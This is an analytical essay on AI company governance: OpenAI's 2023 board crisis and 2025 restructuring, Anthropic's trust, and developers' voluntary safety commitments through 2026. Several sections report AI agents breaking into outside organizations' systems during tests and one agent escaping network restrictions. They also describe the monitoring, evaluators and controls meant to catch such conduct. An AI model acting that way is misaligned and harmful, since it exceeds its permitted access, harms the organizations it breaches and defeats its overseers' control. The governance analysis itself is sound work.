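Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so its directors owe their duties to its charitable purpose. OpenAI's purpose was to develop AI that benefits the public, and its 2018 charter called this a fiduciary duty to humanity. However, as *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* explains, usually only a nonprofit's directors and the state's attorney general can sue over a breach of such a duty.

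Donations did not cover the cost of training large models, so OpenAI created for-profit subsidiaries that could sell equity to investors and grant it to employees. The nonprofit's board still controlled the whole group. One subsidiary's partnership agreement put the charitable purpose ahead of the partners' profits, and OpenAI advised investors to view their investments "in the spirit of a donation". It also promised that licences for artificial general intelligence, which it defined as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, would benefit the nonprofit and humanity instead of investors.

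Investors also accepted a cap on their returns of at most 100 times what they put in, with anything above that going to the nonprofit. At the maximum multiple, Microsoft's $10 billion investment of early 2023 could have returned $1 trillion before reaching the cap. The cap therefore reduced the reward for extraordinary success but left investors and employees with plenty of reason to want growth.

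On paper, this board was more independent than Anthropic's is now. No investor could vote its members out, and they chose their own successors.

### Five days in November 2023

The board had six members. Altman was chief executive, Greg Brockman was president and chairman, and Ilya Sutskever was chief scientist. Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner came from outside the company.

On Friday 17 November, the other directors dismissed Altman at a meeting that Brockman did not attend. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that they had lost confidence in him. They also removed Brockman as chairman but kept him as president, and he resigned the same day. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) reports that, by Brockman's account, Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was the only member of the management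 team who knew of the plan beforehand. The board made her interim chief executive.

By Saturday, investors and employees were pressing the directors to reverse their decision, and sources told reporters that the board wanted both men back. On Sunday the board instead appointed another interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, who had run the video-streaming service Twitch. Murati returned to her old job.

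On Monday, Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI laboratory there. Nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees then signed a letter threatening to join them unless the board reinstated both men and resigned. Microsoft had promised a job to everyone who wanted one. The employees told the directors that they were incapable of overseeing the company and had undermined its mission. Murati signed the letter, as did Sutskever, who had supported the dismissal three days earlier.

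Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman's return, and he and Brockman were back on Wednesday. D'Angelo stayed on the board, joined by Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter, and Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary. Altman had no board seat at first but regained one in March 2024.

The directors had not explained what Altman had been less than candid about. In May 2024, Toner gave examples, saying that he had not told the board before releasing ChatGPT, had not disclosed that he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and had given inaccurate information about safety processes. Two months earlier, the law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI, had concluded that the dismissal followed a breakdown of trust and not a concern about product safety. It thought the board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his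 removal.

The crisis was an imperfect test of whether a board will put safety above profit, because the directors were not trying to stop a particular model. But a board that cannot remove a chief executive it distrusts would probably struggle to stop a release he wanted.

### The power that the charter left out

OpenAI's directors had the legal authority to dismiss Altman. They lost because the company depended on people and computers that its governing documents did not control. Employees could leave, and Microsoft had the servers and extensive rights to OpenAI's technology.

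The researchers' threat to resign and Microsoft's hold on OpenAI's technology would each have been weaker alone. If the researchers had resigned without an offer from Microsoft, they would have scattered among several companies and lost months of work. If Microsoft had kept the technology without the researchers, it would have had fewer people able to improve it. Microsoft's offer to hire the staff combined the two threats, because the staff could then rebuild much of OpenAI at Microsoft.

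This left the directors with a poor choice between keeping their authority over a nearly empty company and handing it to others. In their letter, the employees claimed that the board had told managers that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". That could be true of a charity whose purpose is safe AI, if the dangerous work ended with the company. But in November 2023, the same people would have continued the work at Microsoft, whose directors had no duty to put humanity first.

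### The plan to end the nonprofit's control

Altman's return did not change OpenAI's legal structure. Investors' returns were still capped, and the nonprofit's board could still dismiss Altman, whom they had backed. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit would receive a large stake in it and spend the proceeds on causes such as health care, education and science, but the new company would control the business.

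OpenAI said that it needed far more capital than it had expected and that investors wanted ordinary shares. SoftBank, the Japanese company leading a $40 billion funding round in March 2025, could cut its contribution if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year.

Former employees, legal scholars and AI researchers asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan. They argued that control of the company was the charity's most important asset. A charity can sell a building at a fair price and spend the money on its mission, but money from selling control could not buy back the power to halt a dangerous model. A public benefit corporation's directors would also have wide freedom to decide how much weight to give the mission.

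Others, including a coalition of California charities, feared that the nonprofit would receive too little for what it gave up. In February 2025, a group led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for control of OpenAI. The board rejected the offer, but the bid made a low valuation of the nonprofit's interest harder to defend.

OpenAI abandoned the central part of the plan in May 2025. After discussions with the two attorneys general, it announced that the nonprofit would keep control.

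### The structure adopted in October 2025

The restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. The table compares the two arrangements.

| | Before October 2025 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the business | The nonprofit's board | The foundation, which appoints and can remove the company's directors |
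| Investors' returns | Capped at no more than 100 times | No cap |
| The nonprofit's financial interest | Returns above the caps | About 26% of the shares, plus a right to more if the price rises enough |
| Directors' duty | To the charitable purpose | To balance profit, the mission and other interests, but to consider only the mission on safety and security |
| Who can halt a release | The nonprofit's board and management | The company's board and management, or the foundation's safety committee |

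The OpenAI foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion at the time, according to SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI* (2026), making the foundation one of the largest nonprofits in the world. But it lost the right to receive nearly all the profits if OpenAI became extremely successful.

The most important conditions came from the attorneys general. After investigating the plans for a year and a half, California's Rob Bonta announced concessions in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that were meant to protect the charitable assets, give priority to safety and keep the company in the state. Delaware's Kathy Jennings listed detailed terms in a statement the same day. One requires the company's directors to ignore stockholders' financial interests when deciding safety and security questions. Another lets the foundation's safety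 committee require safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. OpenAI must also notify Jennings before significantly changing its governance.

OpenAI's rule on safety decisions is stricter than the duty of Anthropic's directors. If a model would earn $10 billion this year but has a worrying fault, Anthropic's directors may weigh the money against the fault. OpenAI's directors must ignore the money when deciding whether the model is safe enough. They could still disagree about whether a decision is about safety, since managers can present a one-month delay as a matter of safety or of sales.

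The foundation's independence is the weaker part of the arrangement. Nine of its eleven directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a website run by critics of the company. If the company's directors neglected the mission, most of the foundation's directors would have to remove themselves from the company's board. The agreement with California gave the foundation a year to add one director with no seat on the company's board, and the foundation appointed Paul Christiano on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. Christiano is a well-known AI safety researcher and one of the original trustees of Anthropic's trust. The other director who serves only the foundation is Zico Kolter, who chairs its safety committee.

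### Musk's lawsuit

Musk tried to undo the restructuring in court. He had helped fund OpenAI as a charity and sued it in 2024, when he already owned a competitor, xAI. He claimed Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves at the charity's expense. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026), he demanded up to $134 billion and the removal of both men. OpenAI's lawyers replied that he had given his money without conditions and had once proposed a for-profit structure himself, provided he controlled it.

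On 18 May 2026, a jury in Oakland took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, so it never decided whether his claims had merit. He had three years to claim a breach of charitable trust and two to claim unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims. Musk announced an appeal, and SFist reported that an antitrust question remained open.

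The OpenAI case shows how little a charity can rely on private lawsuits to protect its mission. The public could not sue, and the person who did was a rival with his own motives. He missed the deadline, so the verdict is not evidence that OpenAI kept its promises. Deadlines are a particular problem when a structure changes in stages, because a donor who waits to see where the changes lead may lose the right to challenge the first ones.

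### Whether the structure or the directors failed

One reading of OpenAI's history is that its corporate structure failed. The board had authority over the company but not over the staff and servers that made it valuable, and the staff's shares gave them a financial reason to side with Altman. Toner and McCauley drew this conclusion when they called for regulation.

The other reading is that the directors failed. They gave a vague reason for a drastic step, prepared almost nobody for it, and appointed two interim chief executives in three days. They might have kept enough of the staff if they had documented their case, chosen a successor the researchers respected, and spoken to Microsoft early. In their letter, the employees asked for new independent directors and accused the board of damaging the mission, which they did not themselves reject.

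The staff probably turned against the directors so fast because of the directors' mistakes, but those mistakes led to the directors losing the company because of how it was structured. Elsewhere, a board that mishandles a dismissal may lose money and time, but it rarely faces a partner ready to hire the whole workforce within days.

A developer could remove some of the pressure by renting computers from several suppliers and limiting each supplier's rights to its models. It could not stop its researchers from leaving, though, because California law makes most noncompete agreements unenforceable. This freedom benefits workers, including those who want to leave a reckless company, but it also means that a safety-minded board in California always needs the consent of much of its staff.

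Fan and Nguyen propose a law requiring AI start-ups to have a safety committee on the board. Such a committee would have given OpenAI's directors better information and perhaps a clearer case to put to employees, but it would not have prevented the walkout. The law would also be a binding rule about corporate structure.

Nonprofit control survived in 2025, which is the best evidence for OpenAI's structure. But the board that was supposed to protect that control had proposed giving it up, and the attorneys general helped change the board's mind. They had this influence because charity law let them oversee OpenAI's charitable assets. Anthropic was never a charity, so an attorney general would have much less power to protect its trust from the people who run the company.

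### OpenAI's new structure in 2026

The Hugging Face attack in July 2026 was the first serious trial of the new arrangement. The foundation's safety committee could halt a release, but the models did the damage during an internal test. The committee could also review OpenAI's safety practices during development, but however it used that authority, it did not prevent the attack.

Baker (2026), in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, reported on 2 November that Delaware's justice department had subpoenaed OpenAI, a year after approving its restructuring. California sued two weeks later. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the company and the foundation as defendants. It alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, and ignored or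 missed the early warnings.

Bonta blamed a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). If he proves that, it will be strong evidence that the foundation's control had not changed how OpenAI worked. These are still allegations, and OpenAI says it has since strengthened its safeguards and built more isolated testing environments. The complaint relies on laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance, which California could also have used against an ordinary corporation.

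OpenAI's decision in September to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra reflects better on the structure. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* that the company's researchers had raised concerns, and that its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". A sceptic might not have predicted that OpenAI would give up sales for a safety reason.

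It is less clear how much the structure contributed to the delay, because an ordinary company might have waited too. Managers and researchers seem to have agreed on the delay, so the foundation did not have to overrule anyone. OpenAI had also just disclosed that its agents had entered government websites without permission, and it announced the delay the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump.

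### DeepMind and xAI

After Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the London laboratory's founders spent years negotiating for more legal independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had suggested a legal structure used by nonprofit groups, because they thought no single corporation should control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks without agreeing.

DeepMind had little to bargain with because Google already owned it and was covering its heavy losses. The founders' main threat was to leave. In 2023, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, bringing it further inside the company. Founders who want independence are therefore better off securing it before they take an investor's money, as Anthropic's did. OpenAI's founders also did this, but they still had to renegotiate when they needed more money.

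xAI shows how easily a company can abandon the public benefit form. Musk set it up in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of the form. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had dropped this status by May 2024 without announcing it. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time for betraying its own mission.

Nobody outside xAI knows of any specific safety decision that led to the change, so it may have had a routine administrative cause. But the form protects a mission only while the people who control the votes want to keep it. Musk controlled xAI, and no trust, foundation or public official had to consent to the change.

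### What Anthropic's trustees have done

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have been slow to use their main power, electing directors. Under the original schedule, they could elect a majority of the board eight months after the company raised $6 billion. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calculates that they would have had this right in 2025 at the latest. They elected Reed Hastings in May 2025 and added Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan in 2026. In early October 2026, as loops noted, one of their four seats was vacant again.

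For much of that time, the trust therefore lacked the majority it was entitled to. The trustees may have left seats empty out of caution, since a bad director could do more harm than a vacancy.

The trust's membership has also changed quickly. Two of the five original trustees had left by early 2025, and nobody had yet replaced them. Anthropic later announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, would join. It also announced that Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson, two more of the original five, were leaving, which left the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, as the only original trustee.

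Some of the departures had ordinary explanations. Christiano, for example, took a job at the federal AI Safety Institute. But studies of foundation-owned companies suggest that such companies do best when the foundation's directors think of themselves as the owners. People who serve one-year terms and often leave may find it hard to think that way.

The limited release of Claude Mythos is the main safety decision that outsiders connect with the trust. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the model to selected partners because of its hacking abilities. On 9 June, the company released Fable 5, a model of the same class with extra safeguards, to the general public, while Mythos remained restricted.

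In NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, says that the agreement between the trust and the founders helped Anthropic delay Mythos. He adds that at the time they "felt they were leading the pack". The case is encouraging because the company held back a valuable product and the trustees seem to have supported the delay. But the trustees did not have to force anyone to wait, and the company had less to fear from a rival than it might next time.

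Anthropic put billions of dollars of revenue at risk when it refused the Pentagon's contract terms. The refusal is good evidence that Amodei is willing to lose money over a principle. It is weaker evidence about the trust, because there was no public sign that he and the trustees disagreed.

Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, doubts that Anthropic applies its principles consistently. She told NPR that the company's 2024 partnership with Palantir, whose software the military uses to choose targets, was hard to reconcile with developing AI for humanity's benefit. The trust has not publicly objected to the partnership. Its trustees may have thought it served the mission, since Anthropic has always been willing to work with the military within limits.

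### How much the cases can prove

Four companies are too few to show how often such structures work, and they differ in almost every important way. OpenAI's board lost to its staff and its main supplier, DeepMind's founders lost to their owner, and xAI's controller met no resistance. None of these results reliably predicts how Anthropic's trust would perform.

Outsiders also hear more about failures than successes. If a director tells managers that a model needs another month of tests and they agree, the company may never mention it. Managers may also never propose a bad decision because they know the board would refuse it. In either case, the public record would look the same if the board had done nothing.

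No ordinary corporation is in a position close enough to Anthropic's for a useful comparison. Google DeepMind belongs to a conventional company and has also published a safety framework, but it has Google's large advertising profits to pay for caution. Its conduct is therefore weak evidence of what Anthropic would have done without a trust.

### The test that Anthropic's trust still faces

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 raised $81.3 billion and gave its staff much more to lose from delaying a release. Its 5,300 employees hold shares worth an estimated $232 billion, according to NPR. If that estimate leaves out the founders, the average holding is about $44 million, though senior staff surely hold far more than others. A 10% fall in the share price after a postponed release would then cut the average holding by more than $4 million. Employees other than the founders could sell up to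 10% of their shares on the first day, which reduced their exposure only slightly.

Being listed also has some benefits for safety. Gadinis expects investors' questions to bring out more information about the company. Investors also cannot easily push Anthropic to hurry, because the founders hold most of the general votes. But this would make it just as hard for shareholders to push for more caution. Mark Levine, New York City's comptroller, complained that the founders' control leaves "no avenue for public accountability through shareholder activism", as quoted in HeadTopics' *Anthropic’s massive IPO is a stress test for public benefit corporations*.

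The trust's control of the board is also limited. Anthropic told investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove a majority of the directors. Ortutay (2026) explains in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that the trust elects three of the seven directors on its own. It nominates a fourth, who would complete the majority, but the board's nominating committee must agree to that director's appointment or removal. The founders are expected to control the committee. The Standard reports that Daniela Amodei sits on it under an exemption from Nasdaq's usual rule that such committees be independent.

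That fourth director could decide a dispute. Suppose Anthropic has finished a model, a rival has just released a better one, and the share price is falling. The trust's three directors want two more months of tests, but the three the founders helped elect want to release the model now. The founders cannot easily win the vote if the fourth director sides with the trust. If the fourth director sides with the founders instead, the trustees cannot replace that person without the committee's consent.

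The founders would then have to persuade the trustees or dissolve the trust. NPR reports that dissolving it takes the approval of all seven founders and a majority vote of the shareholders with voting rights. The unanimity requirement protects the trust, because a single founder who sided with the trustees could save it. That protection weakens if all seven come to believe that a delay would ruin the company.

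Outsiders would probably learn of an open conflict. A listed American company must generally report within four business days when a director leaves or the board appoints a new one, and it could hardly keep a shareholder vote on the trust secret. If the trust's directors held back a model while Anthropic was behind, the founders objected, and the trust kept its powers afterwards, that would be the best evidence yet that a corporate structure can put safety above profit. If the fourth director resigned, the committee refused the trust's next nominee, and the company released the model, relying on such structures again would be hard to defend.

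## How far developers have kept voluntary commitments

Directors and trustees who want to hold back a model can cite their company's existing promises. Developers have made such promises to governments and the public since 2023, so outsiders have had time to check some of them.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight safety promises to President Biden's White House. By the end of the year 15 companies had signed on, and Apple joined in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024). The companies promised to test models before release, share information about risks, protect model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) from theft, and let outsiders report flaws. They also promised to label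 AI-generated content, publish what their models could and could not do, study AI's effects on society, and apply AI to problems such as disease.

Most of these promises set no deadline or numerical target, so a company could run a few weak tests before a release and say it had tested the model.

The promises made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 were stricter. Sixteen companies, including one from China, agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also agreed to say which risks they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

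The promise to publish had a deadline, so outsiders could see who was late. Elon Musk's xAI published only a draft in February 2025 and said the final version would follow within three months, but it took about six. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety documentation weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises, but Google said it had kept them.

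A commitment is easier to check when it includes a number. In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to research on controlling superintelligence. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team responsible had never received that share. OpenAI had already dissolved the team by then.

### Scoring the companies

Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) tried to measure compliance systematically in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They broke the eight 2023 commitments into specific criteria and scored each of the 16 companies using what it had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 52%.

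The companies scored particularly badly on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, so the other five must have averaged about 54%.

Scores based on public documents measure disclosure, and they show what a company did only if the documents are honest and complete. A company that scores zero on security may have had poor security, or it may have had good security and kept the details private to protect it. A company that publishes an excellent policy and ignores it can still score well.

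The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which is published regularly, covers more than voluntary commitments. For the December 2025 edition, eight outside experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators, using public material and a questionnaire that some companies did not return. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai each got a D, and Alibaba a D-. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The institute campaigns for stricter rules, but the experts did the grading.

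High grades did not predict good conduct in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic shared the top grade in the index, and OpenAI also had the best score in the study. Less than three months after the index was published, Anthropic withdrew its best-known safety pledge. Seven months after publication, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems.

Scores of this kind also provide little information about models that a company uses only internally. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, April 2025) found that governance of such use appeared to be absent, but acknowledged that outsiders knew little about it. The 2023 promise on testing concerned what a company did before a release. A developer could therefore keep that promise and still lose control of an unreleased model, which is roughly what happened at OpenAI.

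### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In its first safety framework, from 2023, Anthropic made an unusually clear promise. If its safety measures fell behind what its models could do, it would pause training more capable models or delay their release until the measures caught up.

A 2024 version of Anthropic's safety policy added an exception under which the company might lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach a dangerous capability without comparable ones. Anthropic reasoned that it would then be adding little to the overall danger. OpenAI adopted a similar exception in April 2025.

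Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company instead promised to publish a "roadmap" of safety goals and regular reports on its models' risks.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that the company would not help anyone by stopping training while its competitors went ahead. But one company's pause does reduce the danger, unless its customers and researchers move to a competitor and speed up its work.

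The newsletter Transformer called the change "The end of voluntary pauses". Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, was more sympathetic but worried that danger could now grow gradually without setting off an alarm. A company with a fixed threshold has to make a decision on the day the threshold is reached, whereas a company that publishes a series of reports can describe a slightly higher risk in each one.

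Anthropic made the change openly and gave its reasons, and it is better for the public to know that a company will not pause than to rely on a pledge the company would break. Anthropic has also published the promised reports, and METR has reviewed several. But the episode is strong evidence against relying on promises of this kind. The pledge was easy to keep while Anthropic's models were fairly weak, and the company withdrew it, without needing any outsider's agreement, when keeping it might have become hard.

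### Who knew about the 2026 incidents, and when

OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorized traffic from AI agents in May 2026 but did not understand its significance until an audit in July, according to a United Nations panel's account summarized by Rosenbacke and colleagues. OpenAI traced the attack of 11 to 13 July to its own agents only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the breach.

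After OpenAI's announcement on 21 July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations, and it later found a fourth case. The earliest break-in was in April. Anthropic took only nine days to search and report, but it probably would not have looked that month if OpenAI's models had not been caught.

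Meta disclosed on 5 August that its Muse model had broken into another company during a test run by an outside firm. Google took longer to report that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May. It did so on 18 September, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Ten days later, the research group Transluce described attempts by AI agents to hack a Canadian government website. The attempts resembled earlier activity by OpenAI's agents, but Transluce could not confidently say whose agents made them.

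It is hard to show that any of these companies broke a promise. None had publicly committed to telling victims or the public within a set number of days, and most legal duties to report apply only at a higher level of harm. OpenAI's framework required safeguards during development only for models at the Critical level, and it had not yet classified any model at that level. The lack of a clear breach reflects a weakness in the promises more than it excuses the companies, because a company writes its promises around the dangers it expects.

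### What the companies gave up in 2026

In the same year, OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly slowed their own work, though no law required it. The table groups these steps by what came before them.

| Step | When | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic kept Mythos from general release | February to June | Worrying test results, but no incident the company is known to have been aware of |
| OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August | August | The Hugging Face intrusion |
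| Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks | August | The discovery of its own models' break-ins |
| Anthropic and OpenAI promised to accept embedded evaluators | September | Both companies' incidents |
| OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | September | An agent's escape from network restrictions on 20 September |
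| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | September | Poor results in internal tests, and recent incidents with other models |
| Anthropic postponed training its next model from November to January | Autumn | No specific incident, according to Amodei |
| Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait before a new model helps with research | November | No specific incident |

The pauses after incidents show that companies can react quickly, but they are weaker evidence that promises prevent harm. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI faced investigators, angry lawmakers and the risk of lawsuits, so even a company that cared only about profit might have paused for two weeks. The August pause also did not prevent the September escape. OpenAI said it would resume training after the second pause once it was confident in its additional safeguards, so OpenAI itself decides when they are good enough.

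One of OpenAI's steps does look like a safety framework working as written. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and it paused internal work on the model that did not meet its strengthened controls, Reuters reported. OpenAI acted before it had settled the classification, but the intrusion had happened less than a month earlier, so ignoring its own rules would have been especially embarrassing.

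The delay of Mythos is better evidence for voluntary restraint because no public scandal forced it. Amodei later wrote on X that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches essay critical of the company. The delay fits Anthropic's new policy of being more willing to wait when it is ahead.

### The six-week delay

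On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that the company would use the time to move technical staff to safety and security work and to set up computing systems that better protect model weights. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei called the delay a precaution and said such delays are costly.

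Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin in January. Only Anthropic decides when the security work is finished. Meanwhile, Anthropic kept releasing the products that bring in money, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

The essay also presents the best evidence that the delay was real. In its October prospectus, Anthropic had already told investors that it had recently postponed training a new model "for more than a month", partly to guard against theft. Outsiders can believe Anthropic took this voluntary step largely because a binding rule, unrelated to AI, lets investors sue over a misleading prospectus.

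The six-week delay may give the security team the time it needs, but it does little to slow Anthropic's overall pace, as Amodei had called for in September. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), it found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, work that once took a year would take six months, or about seven and a half months with the delay.

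The 14-day wait is harder to check. It applies to research meant to make future models more capable, and exempts work on safety, security and alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend). Much research could fit either description, and Anthropic decides which one applies. For example, an engineer who uses a new model to find faults in a training method might be making the next model safer, more capable or both. Amodei has called the wait an experiment and writes that he hopes to formalize such steps over time.

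### What embedded evaluators can see and say

An embedded evaluator with an employee's access could settle many of these doubts, for example by confirming when training started or checking whether researchers used a model during the 14 days.

Anthropic began giving the outside evaluator METR employee-level access in October, a month after promising it. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can demand narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

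Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit concerned with biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. The consulting firm Accenture will test models and their safeguards through its AI business, Faculty. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to spend at least $1 billion on such work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has less reason than METR to publish a finding that would frighten those businesses.

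Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not own shares in the developer they assess. However, Anthropic still chooses its evaluators, as OpenAI does. Reuters reported (via CNA) that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had become more flexible by mid-October.

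In its report on the speed of research, published on 5 November, METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. He added that the review had begun well before the embedded evaluators and was separate from them.

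His reason is serious, since publishing instructions for speeding up AI research would defeat the purpose of the review. But readers then have to trust METR's judgment, as they previously had to trust Anthropic's. That is still progress, because METR does not profit from Anthropic's sales. A public agency with a duty of confidentiality could go further by reading the removed evidence without publishing it.

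Access also falls short of accountability as Rost defines it, which requires an overseer to be able to see what a company does, make it justify itself, and impose consequences if the answer is not good enough. METR can see what a company does and can push it a little to justify itself by disputing redactions in public, but it has no power to impose consequences.

### The White House accord

The administration turned to voluntary schemes twice in 2026. On 2 June, President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary government review of the most capable models before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). On 29 September, he and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft and Amazon, which had made the 2023 promises, did not sign.

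Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the four layers of checks that each company agreed to set up:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do during training and deployment, and keep them from breaking into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and has problems fixed;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls;
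- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

The accord improves on the 2023 promises by covering models during training, when the summer's problems began. It also gives the board a definite role. A director who has received an auditor's written warning will find it harder to claim later that the board wasn't told.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements, and it has no penalty for a company that ignores it. It also names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so two companies could both comply while one passed a far easier test. The signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time. ABP Live's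 *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord* reported that Trump said the companies "have to self-police".

Under general law, a company that falsely claimed to have hired an auditor might face action for deceiving customers or investors, but one that openly admitted it had not hired an auditor would face only criticism.

The White House task force overseeing the accord adopted its charter in mid-October, according to Gold's *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026). On 3 December its members met the signatories and agreed on the first deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will set up its controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls and "will aim" to have its board committee review its compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord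 on Thursday* (2026). The accord remains nonbinding, as the Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes.

Anthropic had met part of the December goal before it was set, since METR started work in October. For the other signatories, the dates matter even without a penalty, because from January anyone can say that a company without an auditor is late. Hiring an auditor is easier than acting on its findings, and the accord will have done more if an auditor reports a fault and the company delays a model to fix it.

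### The record that would show promises are enough

Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest judging a safety promise by whether it comes with a named responsible person, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a stop that the company has used or tested under independent observation. They think the most revealing number is how many decisions changed after someone challenged them, because good oversight often works before a stop is needed.

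Few of the promises made so far would pass this test. The accord sets dates but no such number. No outsider has yet confirmed that Anthropic kept to its 14-day wait. OpenAI's pauses show that the company can stop, but no observer chose when it did, and OpenAI alone decides when to start again.

For the record on voluntary commitments to be convincing, several developers would have to delay valuable models because of test results, without pressure from a recent scandal, and at least one would have to do so while behind its rivals. Evaluators who were free to publish would have to confirm the dates and reasons for the delays. The companies would also have to keep their thresholds in place as their models approached them, and tell victims about break-ins within days, without waiting for press inquiries. If this continued for a few years, including a poor financial quarter or two for each company,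 it would be reasonable to say that a law requiring the same conduct would add little.

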